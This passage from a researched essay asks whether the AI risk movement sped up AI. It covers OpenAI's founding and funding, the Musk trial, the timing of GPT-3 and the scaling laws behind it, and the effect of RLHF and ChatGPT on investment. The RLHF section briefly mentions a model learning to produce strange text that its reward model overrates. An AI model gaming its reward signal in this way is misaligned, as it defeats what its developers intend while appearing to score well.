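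OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Musk as a man who wanted to be in charge. In his opening statement, William Savitt said Musk cared about beating Google and not about whether OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). While questioning Musk, Savitt implied that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever someone else was in control, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Altman testified that when the founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, Musk first suggested taking 90% of the shares and never accepted less than a majority, CTV News' *Musk wanted 90% of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial* reports.

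Emails published by OpenAI (2024) support much of this. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected that to change quickly and wanted about a quarter of the votes on a larger board. Sutskever and Brockman turned him down a week later. They wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could use AGI to become a dictator, and they objected to a structure that would let Musk do the same. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Fortune (2026).

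But Musk's wish for control in 2017 is consistent with his having feared AI in 2015. Someone who believes that AI could end the world, and that the people building it are careless, has a reason to want control himself. And for the first two years Musk was giving money to a nonprofit in which he owned nothing, which suggests he wasn't doing it to get rich.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't settle why the founders wanted a laboratory. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the case, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Even a ruling on the merits would have decided only whether the founders had set up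 a charitable trust and breached it.

The founders seem to have feared both that AI might kill everyone and that Google, Hassabis, or later Musk might control it alone. They could have taken the first fear from Bostrom. Someone could have the second without hearing of the AI risk movement, but only if they believed that general AI was possible and fairly near. Few computer scientists believed that in 2015. Page and Hassabis did, and Musk knew both, so he might have come to worry about Google without the movement.

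### Musk's money

In November 2015 the founders planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk told Brockman that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

OpenAI received about $135 million in donations while it was purely a nonprofit, roughly a seventh of the announced sum. Under $45 million came from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI's own figures in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Musk gave $38 million, according to reports of the trial. Altman had asked him for $20 million a year for three years in a February 2016 email, which Tech Emails includes among its trial exhibits. Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million during the quarrel of 2017.

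The promise may have mattered more than the payments, because it made a new nonprofit look like a serious rival to Google in the weeks when the founders were hiring. Few other people could have made such a promise believable.

Musk's claims about his connections are less persuasive. He testified that only he could get Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to pick up the phone. But Nadella had asked his own staff about OpenAI as soon as it launched, and in September 2016 Altman brought Musk the draft agreement for cheap computing. The draft required OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, which Musk said made him feel nauseous. Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop that requirement.

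### Open Philanthropy's grant

OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant with a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. It expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage work on safety and policy.

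The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase its number of graphics chips from 600 to 5,000, and estimated that the chips would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. The grant could have paid for more than half of that.

But OpenAI would have survived without the grant. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively. Without Open Philanthropy it would have had less money in reserve, and its leaders would probably have looked for investors sooner. Brockman had written in January 2018 that people they had talked to had a "very large appetite" for investing. He was trying to keep a wavering donor at the time, so he may have been too optimistic, but Microsoft did invest the following year. Losing the grant alone would probably have caused almost no delay.

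Karnofsky has since defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had done more harm than good, and he said much of the point of the grant was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He guessed that a similar company would exist without OpenAI, but he was defending his own decision and didn't say who would have founded the company or when.

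If the $90 million from other donors includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, then Open Philanthropy and Musk together gave about half of OpenAI's donations. A strict counterfactual would remove only the movement's money, which might not include Musk's share because it is unclear whether he belonged to the movement.

The movement also supplied staff. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both men were already OpenAI researchers by the time of the grant, so it can't have brought them there. But it may have made OpenAI a more respectable employer among effective altruists, and the people who joined for that reason could easily have been worth more to the lab than the money.

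### Where would the researchers have gone?

When Musk and Altman drafted OpenAI's public announcement, Musk admitted in his version that the pay was low compared with other offers and said he hoped the goal would matter more to the best researchers. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the founding team. OpenAI then raised each salary by $100,000, which brought each member's pay to $275,000 plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups.

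In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what others were paying people whom OpenAI had hired or wanted to hire.

| Researcher | Pay elsewhere |
|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year in all, offered by DeepMind |
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million a year, offered by Facebook but not in writing |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock |

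Schulman gave up little or nothing by choosing OpenAI, but Zaremba may have given up almost a million dollars a year. Idealism was worth a lot of money to OpenAI, though it didn't have to come from fear of extinction. Brockman wanted researchers to see OpenAI as a neutral group that would work with everyone and that wanted humanity to win rather than any one company. A nonprofit that published its work could have made the same appeal without the movement's arguments.

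Sutskever was the most important recruit. Musk testified that he hired Sutskever away from Google while Page and Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, repeatedly tried to keep him, and that Page never spoke to Musk again. The emails don't show who did most to persuade Sutskever, but on the day of the launch Musk was still asking whether he had firmly agreed to join. Without OpenAI, Sutskever would very probably have stayed at Google Brain. Schulman would probably have gone to DeepMind and Zaremba to Facebook. Goodfellow was already at Google before he joined OpenAI, and he was back there by January 2018.

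It is harder to say what Brockman and Alec Radford would have done without OpenAI. Brockman was an engineer, not a researcher, and had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. He would probably have started or joined another start-up, but not necessarily in AI. Radford, who later trained OpenAI's first GPT model, had no doctorate and was working at Indico, a small company he had helped to found. In 2015 the big labs mostly hired people with doctorates, whereas Musk advised OpenAI's staff on their first day to look for brilliant people who had not finished their degrees. Still, Radford had just written a widely read paper with a co-author at Facebook on generating images, so a large company might well have found him.

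At first, these researchers would have had more computing power at the big companies. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips and that DeepMind gave some of its researchers about 50 each. OpenAI had 600 chips for 55 staff, or about 11 each. Sutskever was asking for money, so he had a reason to make the rivals look strong, but the gap was large.

He also told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. OpenAI did contribute to another lab's work here, but Schulman had led the algorithm's development, and without OpenAI he might already have been at DeepMind.

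### Would investors have paid for a lab like OpenAI?

Hinton's three-person company and DeepMind had each already attracted tens of millions of dollars without a product, mostly from people who were not afraid of AI. A lab led by Sutskever could very probably have raised a similar sum in 2015 on commercial grounds alone.

The closest comparison is Vicarious, a Californian company that wanted to build general AI from ideas about how the brain works. It did pure research for most of its existence and raised money on the strength of its story and smaller results. In 2014 it raised $40 million from investors including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Vicarious is an imperfect test because Musk, who feared AI, invested in it, but Zuckerberg, by a reporter's account, called fears like Musk's "hysterical". Rich people were also willing to fund AI research as charity. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen opened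 a nonprofit AI institute in Seattle in 2014 and chose Oren Etzioni to run it. Etzioni publicly doubted that superintelligence was a threat.

Yet none of these labs became a second OpenAI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy looked for companies that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed its top researchers. It was confident about only two, OpenAI and DeepMind, both of which the movement had helped to start. Vicarious was a possible third, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to be sure. The list may be biased, because two of Open Philanthropy's advisers were OpenAI employees, but it suggests that money for AI research was much easier to find than a lab openly trying to build transformative AI.

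Labs that succeeded tended to end up inside large companies. Google bought Hinton's company and DeepMind, and its parent company, Alphabet, later bought Vicarious. OpenAI's founders had started it to keep Google from controlling AI, so they could hardly sell it to Google. They also refused to merge it into Tesla, although by OpenAI's account Musk's plan included a first-year budget of a billion dollars. An ordinary start-up with the same staff and need for chips would have found both options much harder to refuse.

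Without the AI risk movement and its writings, an independent lab with OpenAI's aims and talent would probably have appeared a few years later or not at all. Most of OpenAI's researchers would have spent those years at Google, DeepMind and Facebook. OpenAI worked mainly on games and robots until 2018, and the field's results up to then would probably have come at most a few months later without it. These are judgements about what a dozen or so people would have done, and they are least certain for Radford, who had no known offer from a large lab.

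## Would someone else have scaled up language models by 2020?

Without OpenAI, someone else would probably not have scaled up language models by 2020, but very likely would have within a year or two after that. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and an equally capable model from another developer would most likely have appeared between the spring of 2021 and the middle of 2022. Google and DeepMind already had the computers, the money and the transformer, and some of their researchers wanted to build much larger models. But neither company had decided to put a large share of its computing into one.

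The answer matters a great deal for judging how much the AI risk movement changed the timing of advances in deep learning, because fear of AI was one of the main reasons OpenAI existed, and OpenAI's GPT-3 convinced other companies that very large language models were worth paying for.

### Calculating the result in advance

At each step in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers measure its error with the loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over a lot of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next.

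Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers at OpenAI and found that the loss depends on the number of weights, N, in a simple way. If the model has plenty of text and trains for long enough, then

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount, however large the model already is. Each doubling of N cuts the loss by about 5%. For models of the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the formula gives

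1.5 billion weights: (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 2.30

175 billion weights: (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ 1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.076 ≈ 1.60

A loss of 2.30 means the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 10%, and a loss of 1.60 means 20%. So anyone who trusted the formula could estimate how much better a model 117 times larger would predict text, before paying to train it.

They still had to trust that the formula, a line fitted to experiments, would hold for larger models. Nobody could prove that it would, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear. They also had to trust that a lower loss would bring new abilities, because the formula predicts only the loss. GPT-3 could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The independent writer Gwern Branwen says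 in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he knows of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that such abilities would appear at that size.

### Baidu measured it first

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu found that deep learning improves along a power law more than two years before OpenAI did, and reported it in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). To vary the amount of training data, they cut each dataset into portions that roughly doubled in size, starting from as little as 0.01% of the whole, and searched for the model that did best on each portion. The experiments would have taken about 50 years on a single graphics chip, so they were spread over many.

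The error fell as a power law of the amount of training data in speech recognition, image recognition, translation and language modelling. Better network designs lowered the curve but didn't make it steeper. The steepness differed greatly between tasks. According to Baidu's exponents, doubling the data cuts the error by about 19% in speech and image recognition, 8% in translation, and only 4% for a model that predicts the next word.

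A company reading these results might reasonably have decided that language was the worst area to spend more money on. Unlabelled text was plentiful, but Hestness and colleagues trained their word models on less than half a billion words. They presented the curves as a guide to improving products and planning computer systems, and did not propose building one enormous language model.

Kaplan and colleagues studied only language, but they covered a much wider range of model and dataset sizes. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion pieces of text. They also varied the shape of the network, which hardly affected the results. The loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. So a lab could make a transformer larger without first inventing a better design.

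They also worked out how to divide compute between model size and training text. By their formulas, the best use of ten times the compute was a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only about 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind later showed that this put too much of the compute into size, but in 2020 it was an argument for building a model as big as GPT-3.

A third group had found much the same law as OpenAI. Four months before OpenAI published, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), by Jonathan Rosenfeld and others, predicted error from model size and data size together, for both images and language. In his thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld writes that OpenAI's language modelling results were very similar to his and confirmed them at a much larger scale. The law itself would therefore have been discovered almost as early without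 OpenAI.

The groups then did very different things. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than any model in its own study. Baidu had no language model of that size until late 2021, and its team broke up. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou went to Google and helped build T5, one of the largest language models of 2019. Mostofa Patwary went to Nvidia and worked on Megatron-LM, another of the largest that year. Heewoo Jun joined OpenAI. So several of the people who had measured the curves were building large models for other companies before GPT-3 came out.

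### Amodei's route to OpenAI

Dario Amodei guided the OpenAI study, but he had learned about scaling at Baidu, where he joined Andrew Ng's speech recognition team in 2014. He has said in interviews that he tried the simplest things, which were making the networks bigger, giving them more recordings and training them for longer, and that the networks kept improving. Hestness and colleagues cite the paper on the resulting system, Deep Speech 2, as an early case of the power law. Amodei and his co-authors had kept the network at 68 million weights while increasing the amount of speech, and the share of words it got wrong fell along a power law.

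Amodei went on to Google Brain and then, in 2016, to OpenAI. He has said that the first GPT results persuaded him that language was the right area to apply what he had seen in speech recognition. At OpenAI he worked with Ilya Sutskever, who had believed since before AlexNet that more data and larger networks would produce better results.

Amodei and Sutskever therefore both got their belief in scaling from experiments that the movement had no part in. The movement contributed by helping to create a company where people with this belief could decide how to spend the budget. Without OpenAI, both men would probably have stayed at Google Brain, where they would have believed the same things and had access to far more chips, but much less say over who used them.

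### From GPT to GPT-3

The GPT models began with Alec Radford. The first GPT, in June 2018, learned to predict the next word in books and was then trained further on particular tasks.

Others had already thought of training a network on plain text first and adapting it later. In January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder released ULMFiT, which used this method to sort texts into categories. In February, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released ELMo, which supplied other language programs with a network trained on plain text. Both used older recurrent networks. Replacing them with a transformer was a natural next step, so GPT by itself probably advanced the field by a few months at most.

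OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019. It was trained on web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had rated well. GPT-2 could write long passages of coherent text, and OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. GPT-3 used nearly the same design but was 117 times as large.

The table lists the main models of the period, with sizes taken from the developers' own papers. Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, part of a study of how GPT-3's methods spread, gives the compute for Google's translation system and for Meena. The other compute figures come from the developers or are calculated from how long each model trained. A dense model uses all its weights on every piece of text, while a sparse model uses only a small part of its network and so can be very large but still take fairly little compute to train.

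| Date | Model | Maker | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2016 | Jozefowicz's LSTM | Google | 1.0 billion | not published |
| Sep 2016 | GNMT (translation) | Google | 0.3 billion | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Jan 2017 | Shazeer's mixture of experts | Google | 137 billion, sparse | not published |
| Jan 2018 | ULMFiT | Howard and Ruder | tens of millions | not published |
| Feb 2018 | ELMo | Allen Institute for AI | 0.09 billion | not published |
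| Jun 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 0.12 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Oct 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.34 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | not published |
| Sep 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | 8 × 10²¹ |
| Oct 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| Jan 2020 | Meena (chatbot) | Google | 2.6 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Feb 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 1.6 × 10²² |
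| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Jun 2020 | GShard (translation) | Google | 600 billion, sparse | not comparable |
| Dec 2020 | Gopher (published Dec 2021) | DeepMind | 280 billion | 6 × 10²³ |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

### The trend without OpenAI

Leaving out OpenAI's models, the largest dense language model grew from BERT's 0.34 billion weights to Turing-NLG's 17 billion in 16 months. At that pace, someone would have reached GPT-3's size after another

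16 × ln(175 ÷ 17) ÷ ln(17 ÷ 0.34) ≈ 9.5 months

which is November 2020, six months after GPT-3. But the answer depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from Google's 2016 model gives a much slower trend, which doesn't reach 175 billion weights until the middle of 2023. Most of that model's weights, though, belonged to a table for its vocabulary of about 800,000 words. Counting only the rest, roughly 0.2 billion, moves the date to the spring of 2022.

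Compute is a better guide than model size because it reflects how much a company was willing to spend. By January 2020, Google had used about a third as much compute on Meena as OpenAI used on GPT-3. The compute used in Google's largest known language training run had grown about 16-fold in the 40 months since its translation system. At that rate, Google would have matched GPT-3 around April 2021. At the field's typical growth rate of 4× to 5× a year, it would have matched GPT-3 in autumn 2020.

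| Trend | Date it reaches GPT-3's level |
|---|---|
| Size of dense models, from October 2018 | November 2020 |
| Size of dense models, from February 2016 | spring 2022 to mid-2023 |
| Google's compute, at its own pace | April 2021 |
| Google's compute, at the field's pace | autumn 2020 |

The earliest date in the size trend relies on models that were partly a response to OpenAI. Cottier describes Megatron-LM as heavily based on GPT-2. Microsoft used Nvidia's Megatron code to train Turing-NLG, seven months after investing in OpenAI. Even BERT's designers used GPT as their main comparison. Without GPT and GPT-2, Nvidia and Microsoft might well have built large models later, or built larger versions of BERT, which could process text but was not designed to generate it.

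The later dates have the opposite problem. They rely on averages that include the years before the transformer, which made large models much cheaper to train and would have sped up growth even without OpenAI.

Google's compute trend is the least affected by OpenAI, since Google wanted better translation and a chatbot for its own reasons. But the trend shows only how much compute Google used, and Google used Meena's very differently from how OpenAI used GPT-3's. Assuming six operations per weight per token, Meena was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, over twenty times as many as GPT-3, and much of that was repeated text. Even with as much compute as OpenAI, Google would not have produced a GPT-3 unless it had also decided to build a much larger model.

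Cottier used the compute record to make his own estimate of when experts would have expected GPT-3. He combined three guesses. The average trend in compute pointed to June 2022 (30% weight). The largest models usually use much more compute than the average, and adjusting for that gave July 2020 (50%). A researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early (20%). Cottier concluded that GPT-3 came 11 months ahead of expectations, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He admits the interval should be wider. The trend he used also includes OpenAI's earlier models, so the delay in a world without OpenAI could be longer.

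### Did the rivals lack conviction?

Branwen argues that OpenAI's rivals could have built GPT-3 but didn't believe in it. He thinks Google Brain was too practical to gamble on a very expensive research model and made its huge sparse models mainly because it could use them in Google Translate. He thinks DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with the right algorithm for each piece, and would scale up a method only once it had clearly worked. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff, so it could not win by copying DeepMind and had little to lose if its bet on scale failed.

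The rivals could have afforded it. GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's study, estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that all the computing for the project cost $49 million, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, according to *Are we in an AI overhang?*, so all that computing would have cost one of them about a quarter of one percent of its yearly research and development budget.

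Other labs' results also looked less encouraging at the time than they do now. Branwen, who was unusually optimistic about scaling, thought the performance of Meena, Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG suggested that the gains were starting to tail off, and he expected that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion weights. GPT-3 surprised him by staying on the scaling curve. Without OpenAI, a Google manager deciding whether to pay for a much larger model would have had those earlier results but not GPT-3's.

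David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models, gives a different explanation in an interview for Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He says that while OpenAI was training GPT-3, he woke up every day afraid that Noam Shazeer would get there first. Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had been talking about models with a trillion weights since 2017, and Google had a transformer much like GPT's. At Google, Luan learned that the obstacle was how Google Brain shared its chips. Each researcher received credits to buy time on them, and anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade about twenty colleagues to give up their own work.

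If Luan is right, some people at Google had the conviction, but none of them controlled enough chips. He thinks Google would have "destroyed us" if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs. Luan has some reason to flatter OpenAI, because he shared in its success, but his account of the credits is specific and fits Google's record of spreading its money over many projects. His account also implies that one executive could have removed the obstacle with a single decision, and Google did merge its efforts in later years.

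Google had also made exceptions before. In 2016 its translation system used more than 300 times as much compute as the trend for language models at the time, and Meena later used about 10 times as much as the trend. By Cottier's figures, GPT-3 was also about 10 times above the trend, so the translation system was much more unusual than GPT-3 by this measure. Google was willing to pay for enormous training runs when it expected them to lead to a product, as with translation. A chatbot was a plausible next product, and after Meena the same group built LaMDA, which had 137 billion weights.

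### How quickly did others follow?

On 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3's announcement, Branwen noted that nobody else had published a dense model larger than Turing-NLG. He doubted that many organisations would change their approach, but acknowledged in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that he had been wrong. By 2022 several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and researchers were calling the result obvious.

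DeepMind was about to start scaling up language models. It trained Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in November and December 2020, but didn't publish it for another year. Gopher finished training seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but DeepMind was further behind than that, because OpenAI had waited a while to make the announcement. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, 14 months before Gopher.

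DeepMind also knew about GPT-3 by then, and seven months was long enough to copy it. Meta's copy, OPT-175B, took only 78 days, including 33 days of training. So we can't infer from Gopher's date when DeepMind would have built such a model without GPT-3's example.

Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher team had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, well before GPT-3 came out, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Without that speedup, DeepMind would have trained Gopher around the middle of 2021.

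DeepMind's stated safety motive for scaling up language models complicates using it as the replacement for OpenAI. Irving, who had come from OpenAI, said the team wanted to use the models in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The plan was to have models communicate with people and help them check the work of other models. DeepMind might still have had this reason to build Gopher if only OpenAI were missing, but probably not if the whole AI risk movement were.

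Even after someone else had proved that the method worked, a rich company could wait a long time to use it. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, which Rethink Priorities counts as 23 months after GPT-3's announcement. The work took less than three months and the paper about four more, so Meta could have started well over a year earlier. Rethink Priorities concludes that Google and DeepMind also had enough engineers and chips, but held back because they didn't know how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve.

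But waiting also made the bet cheaper. OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of GPT-3's, thanks to newer chips and better software. Suppose a sceptical company had been willing to risk only a quarter of what OpenAI paid. If costs fell sevenfold in 24 months, it would have had to wait

24 × ln(4) ÷ ln(7) ≈ 17 months

Some of the better software existed because of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so without them someone else might have taken somewhat longer to scale up language models. Even so, scaling up would have required less conviction each year, and more companies could have afforded to try.

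Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, someone else would have matched one or the other within about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. That is shorter than the one or two years suggested here, but the estimate is for a smaller change. It assumes that OpenAI still existed and released GPT-2, and that GPT-2 had already prompted the same work at Nvidia and Microsoft. It also counts rediscovering the scaling law alone as a match.

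Removing OpenAI altogether also removes those effects. If its researchers had worked elsewhere, Sutskever and Amodei would have added to the support at Google for larger models, and a delay of about one year is a reasonable estimate. If the movement had never existed, DeepMind would also have lacked its safety reason for scaling up, and a delay of two years is more likely. Either estimate could be wrong by a year, mostly because it depends on when a few managers at Google would have let one team use most of the chips.

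## Did RLHF and ChatGPT bring the investment boom forward?

ChatGPT brought the boom in AI investment forward, probably by three or four months, or by about nine if the world would otherwise have had to wait for Google. It sped up AI progress by less, roughly one or two months, because chips and algorithms would have kept improving in the meantime and some of the money was coming anyway. RLHF, which safety researchers at OpenAI developed for language models, accounts for only part of the speedup, because a simpler kind of training would probably have given OpenAI a chatbot that misbehaved more often but still impressed people.

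### How RLHF works

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever a user types. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF trains the model to give answers that people like. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, divides RLHF into three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.

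In the second step, the model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) lists some of the criteria, such as whether an answer follows the instructions, whether it is true and whether it is toxic. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts these rankings:

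probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and 88% if A scores 2 points more than B. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, since it could otherwise learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and the reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read.

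### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, explains why he did it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 essay. He had been writing since 2015 about training AI on people's judgements of its actions. He expected the simple version to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and he wanted to build that version so researchers could work on its failures. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements would cost too much.

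Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered testing the method with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which he wrote with several colleagues, showed that collecting 5,000 judgements took only about five hours, or $36 of labour at the US minimum wage.

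Applying RLHF to language models took longer. Alec Radford helped Christiano with a prototype in mid-2017, but it used the older recurrent networks and didn't look promising. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and improved the method until it seemed ready for products.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after all three steps. People who compared the two at full size preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. But when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, they preferred InstructGPT only 71% of the time, so careful prompting made up some of the difference. Both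 figures include the benefit of supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning added.

ChatGPT put a newer model with this kind of training on a free web page. According to a Forbes report that Willison quotes, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products, then changed their minds in November. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman told Forbes. GeekWire reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In January 2023 Altman told Satya Nadella that 6 million people a day were using it, which was all OpenAI could handle, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million others who tried to sign up.

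### Ten billion dollars, in weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments under Christiano's essay that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited at least half of this to RLHF, because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He expected most of the extra money to come from Google's internal budget and the rest of the industry, and was not referring to Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

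Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought it could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off. By his estimates, products could therefore shift investment by $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that. Christiano had called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but once he saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, he was probably happy to agree to an increase of 2% to 5%.

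They still disagreed about how many weeks that was worth. Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of 2% to 5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that an increase in a single year would bring it forward by less than one. He didn't show a calculation, but a simple one gives nearly the same answer. Spending on frontier models has recently grown about 3.5× a year, so an industry that spends 5% more is ahead of schedule by

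52 × ln(1.05) ÷ ln(3.5) ≈ 2 weeks

and one that spends 2% more is ahead by 0.8 weeks. Taking everything into account, Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, so he gave each dollar three to five times the weight. That turns Christiano's one or two weeks into 3 to 10. The rest came from a small chance that ChatGPT had started a much faster race between Google and Microsoft, and from his expectation that the extra investment would attract more. After ChatGPT was reported to be the fastest-growing consumer application in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. The same increase would turn his 8 to 16 weeks into 12 to 24.

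| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | 2–5% of the total | $10 billion of $200–500 billion, also 2–5% |
| Value of an extra dollar | no special weight | 3–5 times an average AI dollar |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | small | at least half |
| If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | people notice by GPT-4 at the latest | a small chance of a much slower race |
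| AGI comes sooner by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

The total invested matters as much as Habryka's multiplier. Another commenter thought the big technology companies would together invest only about $50 billion in 2023. Ten billion dollars is 20% of that, which comes to nearly eight weeks by the same formula, without any multiplier. Eight weeks is probably too high, because the $50 billion leaves out start-ups, but neither man had good data on the total.

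Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would credit GPT-3, the transformer, Google's decisions and many other causes with enormous effects, which would add up to far more than the investment there was to explain. He later weakened this objection, noting that the squares of independent variations add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could therefore each have moved it by $10 billion (√100 × $10 billion = $100 billion). A commenter added that the effects of separate causes can add up to more than the total, as when a company needs both of its founders and would not exist without either one.

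Christiano's other objection holds up better. He asked how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, because he thought the public would soon have found out how good language models had become even without it. That would have happened at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. He also expected that people who realized later that they had underestimated AI would then invest faster, making up for some of the delay.

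Christiano made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his own work from 2017 to 2020, which included early language model training as well as RLHF. He thought he was among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. Three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his estimate of "a few days".

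### Would supervised training have been enough?

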